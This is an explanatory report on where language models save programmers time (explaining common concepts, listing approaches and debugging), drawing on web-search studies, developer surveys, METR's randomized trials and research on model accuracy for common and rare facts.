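# Where language models help software work: explaining basics, suggesting approaches and debugging

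## How programmers looked for help before and after language models

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and code and responds to requests with text. Programmers took up language models in large numbers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and now use them to write and test code and to find information while they work. Programmers report that the models save them time in finding information by explaining common background knowledge, listing approaches to an unfamiliar problem, and working out why code fails. A problem is unfamiliar if the programmer does not know its vocabulary, tools or usual solutions, even if she is skilled in other areas.

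Before 2022, programmers met all of these needs with books, colleagues and, above all, the web. Comparing language models with these older sources makes it easier to judge what the models add.

### Searching the web while writing code

In *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming* (2009), Brandt, Guo and colleagues watched 20 Stanford students build a web chat room in a laboratory. The students had an average of 8.3 years of programming experience, little of it professional, and 13 of them rated themselves novices in at least one of the technologies involved. They spent 19% of their programming time on the web (25.5 of 135 minutes), in about 18 visits each.

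The researchers sorted those visits by purpose. In *learning*, a student spent up to tens of minutes on an unfamiliar concept, usually with a tutorial. One student who was unfamiliar with AJAX, a technique for updating part of a web page without reloading all of it, searched for "update web page without reloading php", recognised a term in the results, and then searched for "ajax update php". In *clarifying*, which took about a minute, a student understood the idea but not how a particular language expressed it. Several searched for "javascript thread", although JavaScript had no threads as such, and quickly found a forum or blog post that named the function they needed. In *reminding*, the student knew exactly what was missing. One who had forgotten where a limit clause goes in a database query looked it up and returned to his code within ten seconds.

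Debugging by web search worked in much the same way. A student who got the message "XML Filtering Predicate Operator Called on Incompatible Functions" pasted it into a search engine and found a message board that showed the faulty line next to a corrected one. He fixed his program without fully understanding the cause. The method depended on someone else having met the same error and written about it.

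Brandt and colleagues also analyzed a month of queries to a search portal for Adobe Flex, a toolkit for building web applications, to see whether these habits held outside the laboratory. From 101,289 queries they picked 300 search sessions to classify by hand, and could judge the purpose of 252. Of those, 22% looked like learning and 78% like reminding. The logs held too little context to identify clarifying. Reminding is probably less common among programmers in general, because all 300 sessions came from 19 heavy users of the portal, who likely had less to learn about Flex than newcomers.

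It is also a share of visits, not of time. In the laboratory, the shortest half of visits, each under 47 seconds, took up only 14% of the time on the web, while the longest tenth took up 41%. A tool that shortens reminders saves a few seconds many times a day, while one that shortens learning reduces visits that last tens of minutes.

Brandt and colleagues also noticed programmers searching the web to list possible solutions, which they called an emerging style of problem solving. They added that programmers lacked tools for quickly understanding and evaluating the results.

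### Looking up a known item and exploring a subject

Researchers who study search in general had already made a similar distinction. The editorial *Supporting Exploratory Search* summarises the 2006 version by the information scientist Gary Marchionini. He distinguished lookup, in which a person retrieves a known item, from exploratory search, in which a person learns about or investigates a subject and needs to browse as well as query. Athukorala et al. (2016) used the distinction to design tasks for a controlled experiment. The lookup tasks were finding a fact, reaching a particular page and answering a question, while the exploratory tasks were comparing things, acquiring knowledge and planning.

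A post on the search blog The Noisy Channel gives a more practical test. A search is to some extent exploratory unless the searcher knows exactly what she wants, knows exactly how to ask for it, and expects either to get it or to learn that it is unavailable. By this test, learning is exploratory but reminding is not. Clarifying is exploratory only because the searcher does not know exactly how to word the query. One student who searched for "prototype request" while using the Prototype library told the researchers that he did not know the name of the function, only that it was "probably similar to that".

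In this report, *focused search* means looking for one exact fact, page or document that the searcher would recognise on sight. *Search-like synthesis* means answering a general question by combining what many sources say into one explanation fitted to the person asking. A search engine handles focused search well because the page it finds is the answer. For a general question, it returns many pages that the programmer has to read and combine. The students in the 2009 study opened several results in separate tabs, skimmed them, and judged them partly by how they looked. One distrusted any page that advertised "free scripts!". A language model combines the information itself and returns a single text, which greatly reduces the reading but also removes the visual clues about who wrote what.

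### Where a model's answer comes from

The material in that text can have three origins, and they matter because they fail in different ways.

One source of a model's answers is its training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting text. Afterwards the numbers reflect what the training text contained, most reliably where thousands of pages repeated the same thing. The model cannot look up a page in them, and they stop changing when training ends. It can therefore explain common ideas well, but may misstate or omit a detail that appeared on only one page or changed last month.

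A model can also use the text that accompanies a request, such as a pasted error message, a file of code or a server log. This text may include details that were not in the training data, such as the names used in a company's private program. The model has no information about the parts of that program that nobody included.

The last origin is retrieval. Software around the model searches the web or opens a manual and adds the text it finds to the request, and the model writes its answer from that text. This brings in current and obscure facts, provided the search finds the right page, and can give the programmer a link to the source. An answer often mixes all three origins, and without links a reader cannot tell which origin a sentence came from. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 52% of the 13,945 people who answered a question about citing sources in AI answers called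 it very important, and another 41% called it important or somewhat important.

Help from a language model also depends on who carries out the steps. An *assistant* is a language model that a person uses through conversation. The model proposes a change, and the person makes it, runs the program and reports back. An *agent* is a language model that reads files, runs programs and edits code itself over many steps. The same model can serve as either. The difference is large in debugging, where an assistant works from the error message that the programmer chose to paste, while an agent can run the failing program, read the new message, change a line and run it again. DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025), from Google's research programme on software delivery, treats chat and agent mode as separate ways of working, alongside code completion and broad, coordinated code changes. Many studies of "AI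 tools" combine these ways of working, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### One task, four questions

Suppose a competent programmer has to limit a web service to 100 requests per minute so that heavy use cannot overload it. She has never built such a limit, and she asks four questions while building it.

The first manual a programmer opens mentions a "token bucket", and she asks what it is. It is a counting method in which a service keeps an imaginary bucket of tokens, adds new ones at a steady rate up to a maximum, and removes one for each request it accepts. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses requests. Many pages explain this in roughly the same way, so a good answer is a search-like synthesis that combines them for someone who knows web services but not this method.

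She is doing a focused search when she asks, *How large a burst does our library allow by default, in the version we have installed?* The question has one right answer, probably on one page of documentation, and she would recognise it at once. A fluent explanation of what bursts are would not help her, and the default from the version before or after hers would be worse than no answer.

*What ways are there to limit requests?* She could count requests in each clock minute, count them over the past sixty seconds, use a token bucket, or put a ready-made gateway in front of the service without changing her own code. Listing several distinct approaches before choosing one is called *option generation*. Until she knows the vocabulary, she has to start by searching for a description of her problem, as the student unfamiliar with AJAX did.

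Suppose a programmer is debugging a limit of 100 requests per minute that lets 200 through. General knowledge is enough to list possible causes. The service may run as two copies, each of which counts to 100 on its own. The counter may reset on the minute, so that 100 requests just before noon and 100 just after all pass within two seconds. Or a token bucket that starts with 100 tokens may gain another 100 over the first minute. No web page can tell her which of these happened, because that depends on her code and how her company runs it.

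Early research on how people used language models sorted their requests into broader categories. *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic* (Etsenake and Nagappan, 2024) reviewed 88 studies and reports of programmers working with models and found four types of request. One type, learning or exploration, included both asking what something means and asking how one might build it. These requests made up a modest share of the total in the studies that counted them. Requests for task-specific material, such as finished code, were far more common. Those studies predate today's models and agents and are useful mainly as a record of early habits.

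### Which tasks developers give to AI

The largest regular source on current habits is the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it. Programmers who have given up the site for an AI assistant are therefore probably underrepresented.

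Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) covered 13 tasks and offered five answers for each, from "currently mostly AI" to no plans to use it. In its best-known result, 54.1% search for answers mostly with AI, while 20.7% debug or fix code that way. Both are percentages of the 11,202 people who chose "currently mostly AI" for at least one task. Adding up the five answers gives about 30,000 people per task, and as shares of that total the figures are about 20% and 8%.

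| Task (2025) | Published "mostly AI" figure | Mostly AI, of all who answered | Partly AI | No plans to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for answers | 54.1% | about 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Learning new concepts or technologies | 33.1% | 12% | 33% | 27% |
| Learning about a codebase | 20.8% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| Debugging or fixing code | 20.7% | 8% | 33% | 30% |
| Writing code | 16.9% | 6% | 41% | 24% |
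| Deployment and monitoring | 6.2% | 2% | 7% | 65% |

In 2025, about one respondent in five used AI for most of their searching, and about one in twelve used it for most of their debugging. Including partial use, the figures were roughly 59% for searching and 40% for debugging, a smaller relative gap. "Search for answers" covers both the token bucket question and the question about the default setting, so the survey cannot show which kind people were asking.

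The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses and changed the task question to a list of things people use AI for. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives 67% for generating code in familiar areas, 61% for debugging, and 20% for deploying, operating or troubleshooting production systems (software that customers already use). *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), from the software training and consulting firm Ardan Labs, reports slightly higher figures for the first two tasks (69.3% and 63.8%) and adds 59.4% for answering straightforward technical questions and 49.7% for understanding a new codebase. Neither account states which respondents its percentages are based on, so comparing the 61% for debugging with the previous year's 40% would prove little. Comparing tasks within each year is safer. In 2025, debugging was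 clearly less common than searching for answers, and in 2026 it was about as common as asking technical questions, or slightly more so.

The spread of agents may be part of the reason, since an agent can run the code it is fixing. In 2025, about 31% of respondents said they used agents at work. In 2026, Stack Overflow found that 66% of AI users worked with coding agents and 63% with chatbots, though this question had also changed.

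Older sources of help remain in use, with 83% of respondents still searching online for answers and 70% asking an AI. In February 2026 Stack Overflow also polled almost 900 of its users about learning, with OpenAI as a research partner. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 64% used AI to learn, up from 44% in 2025, but that only 1% used AI alone, and 58% combined it with technical documentation. Experienced developers were about as likely to go first to the documentation (30%) as to an AI (29%), while 36% of early-career developers went to AI first.

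Trust follows the same pattern. Of the 14,304 people who answered the trust question in 2026, 48.0% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Another 16.3% trust it for low-risk work only, and 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 6.6% trust it for important decisions too, and 12.3% do not trust it for most work. Stack Overflow counts everyone with some degree of trust, 87% in total, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. Much of the jump is probably due to the change in wording. In 2025, respondents rated their trust on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". A programmer who somewhat distrusted AI output then could say in 2026 that she trusts it when she can check it, without having changed her mind.

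How easily a programmer can check an answer depends on what she asked. The programmer with the request limit can confirm a default setting in the manual for her version, and can test a suspected cause of the 200 requests by changing one thing and sending them again. A list of approaches is harder to check, because the most harmful error would be a missing option.

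## What saving time means and what trials have measured

A language model saves a programmer time on a task if asking it and checking its answer take less time than doing the task without it, after allowing for wrong answers. A simple piece of bookkeeping, meant only as an illustration, shows how these amounts fit together:

S = pT − q − v − e(L − T)

S is the average time saved per task, T is the time the task takes without AI, and q is the time spent asking and waiting. The *checking time*, v, is how long a person needs to find out whether the answer is right. The chance of a usable answer is p, and the chance that the answer is wrong but passes the check is e. L is the time lost later because of such an answer, including the time to do the task properly.

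The formula averages the programmer's time over three possible outcomes. She spends q + v in every case. With probability p, she is then finished. With probability e, she wrongly thinks she is finished and loses L later. Otherwise, she notices the error and does the task without AI, which takes T. Her average time with AI is q + v + eL + (1 − p − e)T, and subtracting this from T gives S.

Suppose the programmer adding a request limit to her web service would need 20 minutes to piece together from web pages what a token bucket is. Asking a language model takes her 1 minute, and checking the answer takes 3. The answer is usable 80% of the time, and 5% of the time she accepts a wrong one and later loses two hours to it. She saves 0.8 × 20 − 1 − 3 − 0.05 × (120 − 20) = 7 minutes on average. If she skips the check, she saves those 3 minutes but accepts a wrong answer 20% of the time instead of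 5%, and loses 5 minutes on average.

The result is different for her question about the default burst size in her version of the library. Suppose she could find the answer in the manual in 5 minutes, while asking the model takes 2 minutes and checking its answer takes 3, because she has to open the same manual to check. Even if the model is always right (p = 1 and e = 0), asking saves her no time.

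The size of T matters most when comparing people. A newcomer and an expert may spend the same few minutes asking and checking, but the expert has much less time to save. The formula also counts waiting as lost time, although the developer could do something else meanwhile, and it leaves out what she learns and how tired she is at the end.

### Experienced developers in their own code

Nobody can measure S for a single task, because a programmer can do a task for the first time only once. A randomized trial instead randomly assigns many tasks to be done with or without AI and compares the average times. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, has run two such trials with programmers working on their own projects.

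In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers of well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone may read. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and contributed 1,500 sets of changes to it. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bug reports, feature requests and other work, divided into tasks of about two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, they could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it would not help. Most used Cursor, a code editor that includes an assistant and an agent, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For tasks without AI, they could still use search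 engines, even ones that use some AI internally, so the trial compared AI with older ways of finding help.

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without, and they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Among experts who had read a description of the trial, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers a 38% cut.

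The plain averages differed by 34%. The tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure is adjusted for this. The times include work done after another contributor had reviewed the code, so they cover fixing mistakes the reviewer caught but not mistakes that surfaced months later.

Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video by hand and analysed the 84 hours that met their standards. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information, and a larger share writing requests, waiting for the model, reviewing its output, and doing nothing visible on the screen. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9%.

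The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. This suggests that p was low, though it is only a rough guide, since a developer might accept code and then rewrite it, or reject it and get a better version on the next attempt. All the developers reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing it by hand.

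### Why familiarity may have mattered

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five of them, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other nine.

One of the five likely causes is over-optimism. The developers did not have to use AI, but they kept using it while it slowed them down, partly because they thought it was helping. The other four are the low reliability of the models, the size and complexity of the projects, the developers' familiarity with those projects, and tacit knowledge, meaning what a team knows about its code and purposes but has not written down. For example, one developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data. The model had no access to this information, and he found such things very hard to explain to it.

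Familiarity with the task matters most for judging the kinds of help programmers report. Before the coin flip, developers rated each task from 1 ("Never done this type of task before") to 5 ("I am an expert at this type of task"). AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5. They also rated how much documentation, reference material or searching they would need, and AI apparently slowed them down more when they expected to need little.

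Both findings fit the formula, since a developer who can do a task from memory has a small T but still has to ask the model and check its answer. The evidence is only moderate, because Becker and colleagues collected these ratings for just the second half of the tasks, and they warn that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about subgroups. The finding about outside resources is weaker still, because the paper defines the top rating as being able to work entirely from memory, but then describes high ratings as a high need for outside resources.

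The developers' comments also suggest that AI helped more with unfamiliar tasks. One was using Git hooks (small programs that run automatically when a programmer saves a set of changes) for the first time, and thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another had never written a particular kind of test and got a working solution on the third request. A third learned from Cursor that his own project already contained a helper function for the test he needed. However, a developer who maintains a specialised part of a project saw no way for an agent to do better than he could. The three hours is only an estimate, and these developers misjudged the overall effect of AI. Their accounts of which tasks were new to them are easier to trust.

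Inexperience with Cursor does not explain the slowdown well. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed down about as much as the rest, and the newcomers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. There is also only weak evidence that developers with AI did more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, but that difference could easily be chance, and more lines may only mean wordier code.

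Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which programmers worked 56% and 21% faster with AI. Those programmers did set exercises, such as building a very basic web server, which required little knowledge of existing code. The experiments also used older models and different people, so comparing them with the later result does not isolate the effect of familiarity with the code, but the difference is what one would expect if familiarity matters. Becker and colleagues think their result is compatible with large savings in small new projects and in unfamiliar code, but they tested neither.

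### The second trial and the tasks missing from it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers had already moved to more capable agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026). *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

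| Developers | Tools from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 who were new | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so either group may have saved no time. Ten of the original 16 chose to return, and they worked on different tasks for a third of the pay ($50 an hour instead of $150). The change from +19% to −18% may therefore reflect these differences as well as half a year's progress in AI.

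Familiarity does not easily explain the new developers' results. Some of them worked on smaller and younger projects, where the first trial suggests savings should be larger, yet their estimated saving is the smaller of the two. The intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance. The new developers were also experienced and, like the others, worked on their own projects, so most of them probably knew their code well.

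The larger problem is that the trial left out some developers and tasks. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

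Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Her average saving across all ten would be 31%. If she keeps the three with the 80% saving out of a trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%, even if it is perfectly run.

METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the savings, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it called its data only very weak evidence of how much more. Developers held back the tasks on which they expected to save the most time. But this selection hides large savings only if their expectations were at least partly right, and the first trial had shown that developers' expectations about AI could be badly wrong.

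Developers in the second trial again forecast each task's time with and without AI, so its published data allow a rough test of whether they can predict where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimates a time saving of 6% for the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem able to predict to some extent where AI helps, even if they exaggerate how much. The evidence is thin, since the post gives no margins of error and TFD chose the one-hour threshold, after trying others, because it produced a larger difference.

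TFD also estimated savings for individual developers, the highest of which was 25%, and how the missing data might change the average. If half of all tasks and developers are missing, and the missing half resembles the most favourable part of the sample, the average saving is about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large effects, and does not present this figure as a best guess. The figure could still be too low, because the missing tasks may include some with far larger savings than any in the sample. For example, a task that takes two hours with AI and twenty without is a saving of 90%, which reweighting the submitted tasks cannot reproduce.

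Parallel work also makes time savings hard to measure. Some developers started an agent on one task, worked on something unrelated while it ran, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. A programmer who does this can use most of her waiting time for other work, which lowers q. A trial that measures one task at a time captures little of that gain.

Neither trial recorded whether a developer was asking for an explanation, a list of approaches or the cause of a bug. The first trial's familiarity ratings are the closest substitute. They give some reason to expect explanations and lists of approaches to save more time than help with routine changes, since people usually ask for them when the work is unfamiliar. The case is weaker for debugging, because a bug can be just as hard to find in familiar code.

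### Time saved now and time lost later

The formula includes time lost later only when the answer is wrong. A correct answer can also lead to lost time if the programmer does not understand the code and later has to change it.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. The researchers randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Both used GPT-4.1. The students then answered questions about their own code without being able to see all of it. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features, and all of them could use the chatbot but not the agent.

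The students with the agent finished the game sooner and met more of its requirements, but they did much worse on the questions. In the last part they met slightly more of the requirements than the chatbot group because they started with a more complete game. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for the quality of that first version, the students with the agent did worse than the chatbot group.

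The chatbot in this experiment was much more limited than an ordinary assistant. It could not see the student's code, helped only with syntax, and gave at most five lines at a time. The result therefore mainly compares writing code oneself with having an agent write it, and should not count as evidence against asking a model for explanations. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 52 developers, AI lowered comprehension scores except when people used it for explanations.

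### Time per task, amount of work and new work

If AI halves the time a programmer needs for some of her tasks, she can finish the day early, do more of the same work, or take on work she would not have attempted before. Studies that count code, tasks or hours measure different mixtures of these outcomes, so their results can differ widely without contradicting each other.

METR (2026) gives a simple example in a note on how people change their choice of tasks. An engineer works eight hours a day, and each document or pull request (a proposed change to the code) takes her an hour. Before AI, she does four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, so she now does four documents and eight pull requests.

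There are two ways to calculate her gain. Her old workload of four documents and four pull requests would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new workload of four documents and eight pull requests would once have taken twelve hours and now takes eight, a gain of 50%. The increase in the value of her work lies between these figures, depending on how well extra pull requests can substitute for extra documents. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, one of the formulas METR uses, the increase is 41%.

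The figures differ much more when the change in speed is larger. If a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the same reasoning gives a gain of 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. An engineer who says that AI has made her three times as fast may be right about the work she did this week, yet be producing only a little more than twice as much value.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics behind this ordering. The derivation assumes that the engineer divides her time to get the most value and that she knows how much AI speeds up each task. The first METR trial gives reason to doubt the second assumption. An engineer who overestimates AI may move her time towards work it does not help with, and the ordering can then fail to hold.

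METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it easy. Such work seems to be common. In a February 2026 analysis, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing this by the time the staff spent gave savings of between about 1.5 and 13 times, depending on the person. But for one staff member whose finished changes METR checked, 3.5 of 8 would not have been done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, the share of such work was 27%.

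METR also has other reasons for treating these multiples as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The staff's own estimates were lower than the language model's. The sessions cover only the tasks people chose to give to Claude Code, and leave out meetings and other work. Time spent with AI includes only ten-minute periods when the person typed something, so a long wait isn't counted even if the person spent it idle. The person with the highest multiple kept more than two agents running at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

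Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of contributors' working days, the finished code would have taken an engineer without AI more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody can do 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so something large has changed. Epoch AI calls the figures an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

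Thomas Kwa of METR took the opposite approach and estimated people's output from the amount of code they write. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this means each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. That is a big assumption, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also found, across 718 ordinary companies, that AI increased coding by more than it increased software output.

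Counting code can also understate the value of explanations and lists of approaches, since neither leaves any code behind. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks in the summer of 2026. In weeks when an engineer used twice as much AI as usual, measured by the text that passed through coding agents, she contributed only about 10% more sets of changes. This may be partly because engineers use agents for much besides writing code. In a company survey, people in technical roles rated the agents they had used that week, and in 89% of these ratings they had used the agent for something other than writing code, such as analysis, research or planning. We can't tell from a count of code changes whether that time was well spent.

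### How far to trust programmers' own estimates

Most claims that language models save programmers time come from programmers. After the first METR trial, some people concluded that such claims are worthless. The developers in the trial had used the tools for weeks and knew their own work extremely well, but they still misjudged the effect by 39 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

One of the 16 developers, who goes by Ruby, discussed the result in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* (2025). In the replies, one reader told him he was looking for reasons to dismiss a study that had shown his memory was wrong. Another argued that AI slows down most developers on all but the simplest tasks, and that anyone who feels faster should examine closely why they believe it. Ruby accepted that he now had less reason to trust his sense of being faster. The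 estimate of AI's effect on his own speed in the trial ranged from a 40% speedup to a 200% slowdown, which shows how little one can conclude from a single person's results.

People in the discussion also suggested explanations for the error. Ruby said that in his everyday work, though less so in the trial, he would switch to something else while a model was running and stay on it long after the model had finished. Several people suggested that AI makes work less tiring without making it shorter, and that programmers judge their day by how they feel at the end of it. This seems plausible and would explain why people keep using a tool that slows them down. METR looked for evidence that developers were trading speed for ease but could not determine whether they were.

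The developers misjudged how their work compared with an imagined version of the same work without AI, which is the comparison people have to make in most surveys. They timed their own tasks, and the 19% figure rests on those reports. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were also fairly good, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

People report large gains in surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them 3 times as fast, while the median answers to three different questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It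 could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value of what they produced. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Self-reports of time saved are sometimes low, though. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although they reported saving only half an hour a week. People can evidently like a tool without believing that it saves them much time, at least when the question asks for hours, so satisfaction is a poor measure of time saved.

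Computer records are of limited use for checking such reports. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had increased their productivity, and logs showed that the amount AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, against 75 for people who did not use AI. This difference is equally consistent with higher productivity and with AI users having more code to write and correct, and it doesn't measure the time per task.

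The main reply to the objection is that trials miss the tasks that people refuse to do without AI, which may be the tasks where it helps most. Self-reports at least cover these tasks. Even in the first trial, Ruby had held back important and daunting work, along with large open-ended projects, so the 19% slowdown may be too pessimistic an estimate for his work as a whole.

The reply is a good reason not to treat the measured averages as the whole effect, but it does not make the survey figures reliable. Refusing to work without AI for $50 an hour is strong evidence that a developer values it, though she may value the comfort as much as the time saved. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Programmers' reports are more useful for finding out which tasks AI helps with than for measuring how much time it saves.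 The trial results are mostly consistent with those reports. Developers in the first trial said that AI helped most with unfamiliar work, where the measured slowdown was smaller, and in the second trial the savings were larger on the tasks where developers had expected savings.

METR is considering several other designs, each with drawbacks. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of the enthusiasts. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent developers from choosing what to submit. It would also allow researchers to test explanations, lists of approaches and debugging separately, but developers may have no reason to care about tasks they did not choose.

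## Explaining the basics by combining many sources

The programmer who asks what a token bucket is could find dozens of pages about it, but none written for her. A networking textbook may describe the method in bytes and packets, a gateway's manual may list settings without explaining them, and a blog post may compare the method with three others. In search-like synthesis, a language model explains what such pages have in common, in terms of web requests because she asked about those. She can then ask about any step that is unclear.

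Asking a model makes sense only if it is usually right about matters that many people have written about, if reading its answer takes less time than finding and combining several pages, and if the programmer understands the answer well enough to use it. Even a quick, correct explanation is of little use if the programmer misunderstands it and chooses the wrong settings.

### Accuracy on common and rare subjects

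During training, each passage of text slightly changes the model's internal numbers. Thousands of passages about token buckets use different words and examples, but nearly all describe the same basic method. Their effects add up where they agree, while mistakes differ from page to page and mostly cancel out. A default setting that appears on a single page has only a small effect, which later training on other text can easily weaken.

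The best-known evidence for this comes from general knowledge questions. For each question, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned the same people, places and things as the question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents, across several question sets, training datasets and model sizes. The paper also reports causal evidence, so the pattern probably does not arise only because questions about rare subjects are harder in other ways.

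Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer the rarest questions competitively. It also found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on the training documents. Many assistants can now search the web, so the 2022 estimate is a poor guide to how they handle rare facts, though the paper still explains well why common facts are easy for them.

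Repetition across pages helps only if most of them are right and use terms the same way. Some authors use "leaky bucket", a close relative of the token bucket, to mean a queue that releases requests at a steady rate, and others use it to mean a counter that behaves just like a token bucket. An answer that merges the two descriptions can be wrong even if every page it draws on is right.

The most detailed test on programming questions is from 2023. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared each reply with the answer the asker had accepted, and with documentation and tutorials. They found incorrect information in 52% of the replies.

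They counted a reply as incorrect if it contained a single error of fact, code or terminology, so some of the 52% may have been good enough to use. The most common error, found in 54% of the incorrect replies, was misunderstanding the question. For example, one person asked how to use the keywords that make parts of a C++ program public or private, but ChatGPT explained the benefits of hiding a program's internal details.

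ChatGPT also did better on questions that more people had viewed, and views are a rough sign of how much had been written about a question. It was correct on 55% of the most viewed questions, 46% of the middle group and 42% of the least viewed. It was correct on 53% of questions from before its release and 42% of later ones. Kabir and colleagues conclude that it did better when its training data covered the topic more fully. This fits the general knowledge results, although the newer questions may also have been harder, since people had already asked many of the easy ones.

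ChatGPT correctly answered 48% of conceptual questions and 45% of debugging questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result does not fit the idea that models are especially good at explaining. However, the conceptual questions on Stack Overflow are probably harder than a basic question such as what a token bucket is, since people often post when they can't find the answer elsewhere.

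Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise behind the 52% figure with a newer model. The closest comparison is *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a test of short factual questions about programming and computing. GPT-4o answered 50.7% of them correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode 55.4%, and o3 62.1%. Better models have since replaced all three. Answering such questions is also more like focused search than general explanation, so these scores probably understate how often a model explains a common idea correctly. Models are particularly weak on exact names, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) still treats invented software packages as a danger in models released as recently as March 2026.

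A current model is unlikely to explain the token bucket incorrectly. This judgement is based on how training works and how much models have improved, because no recent study has measured the error rate for such explanations.

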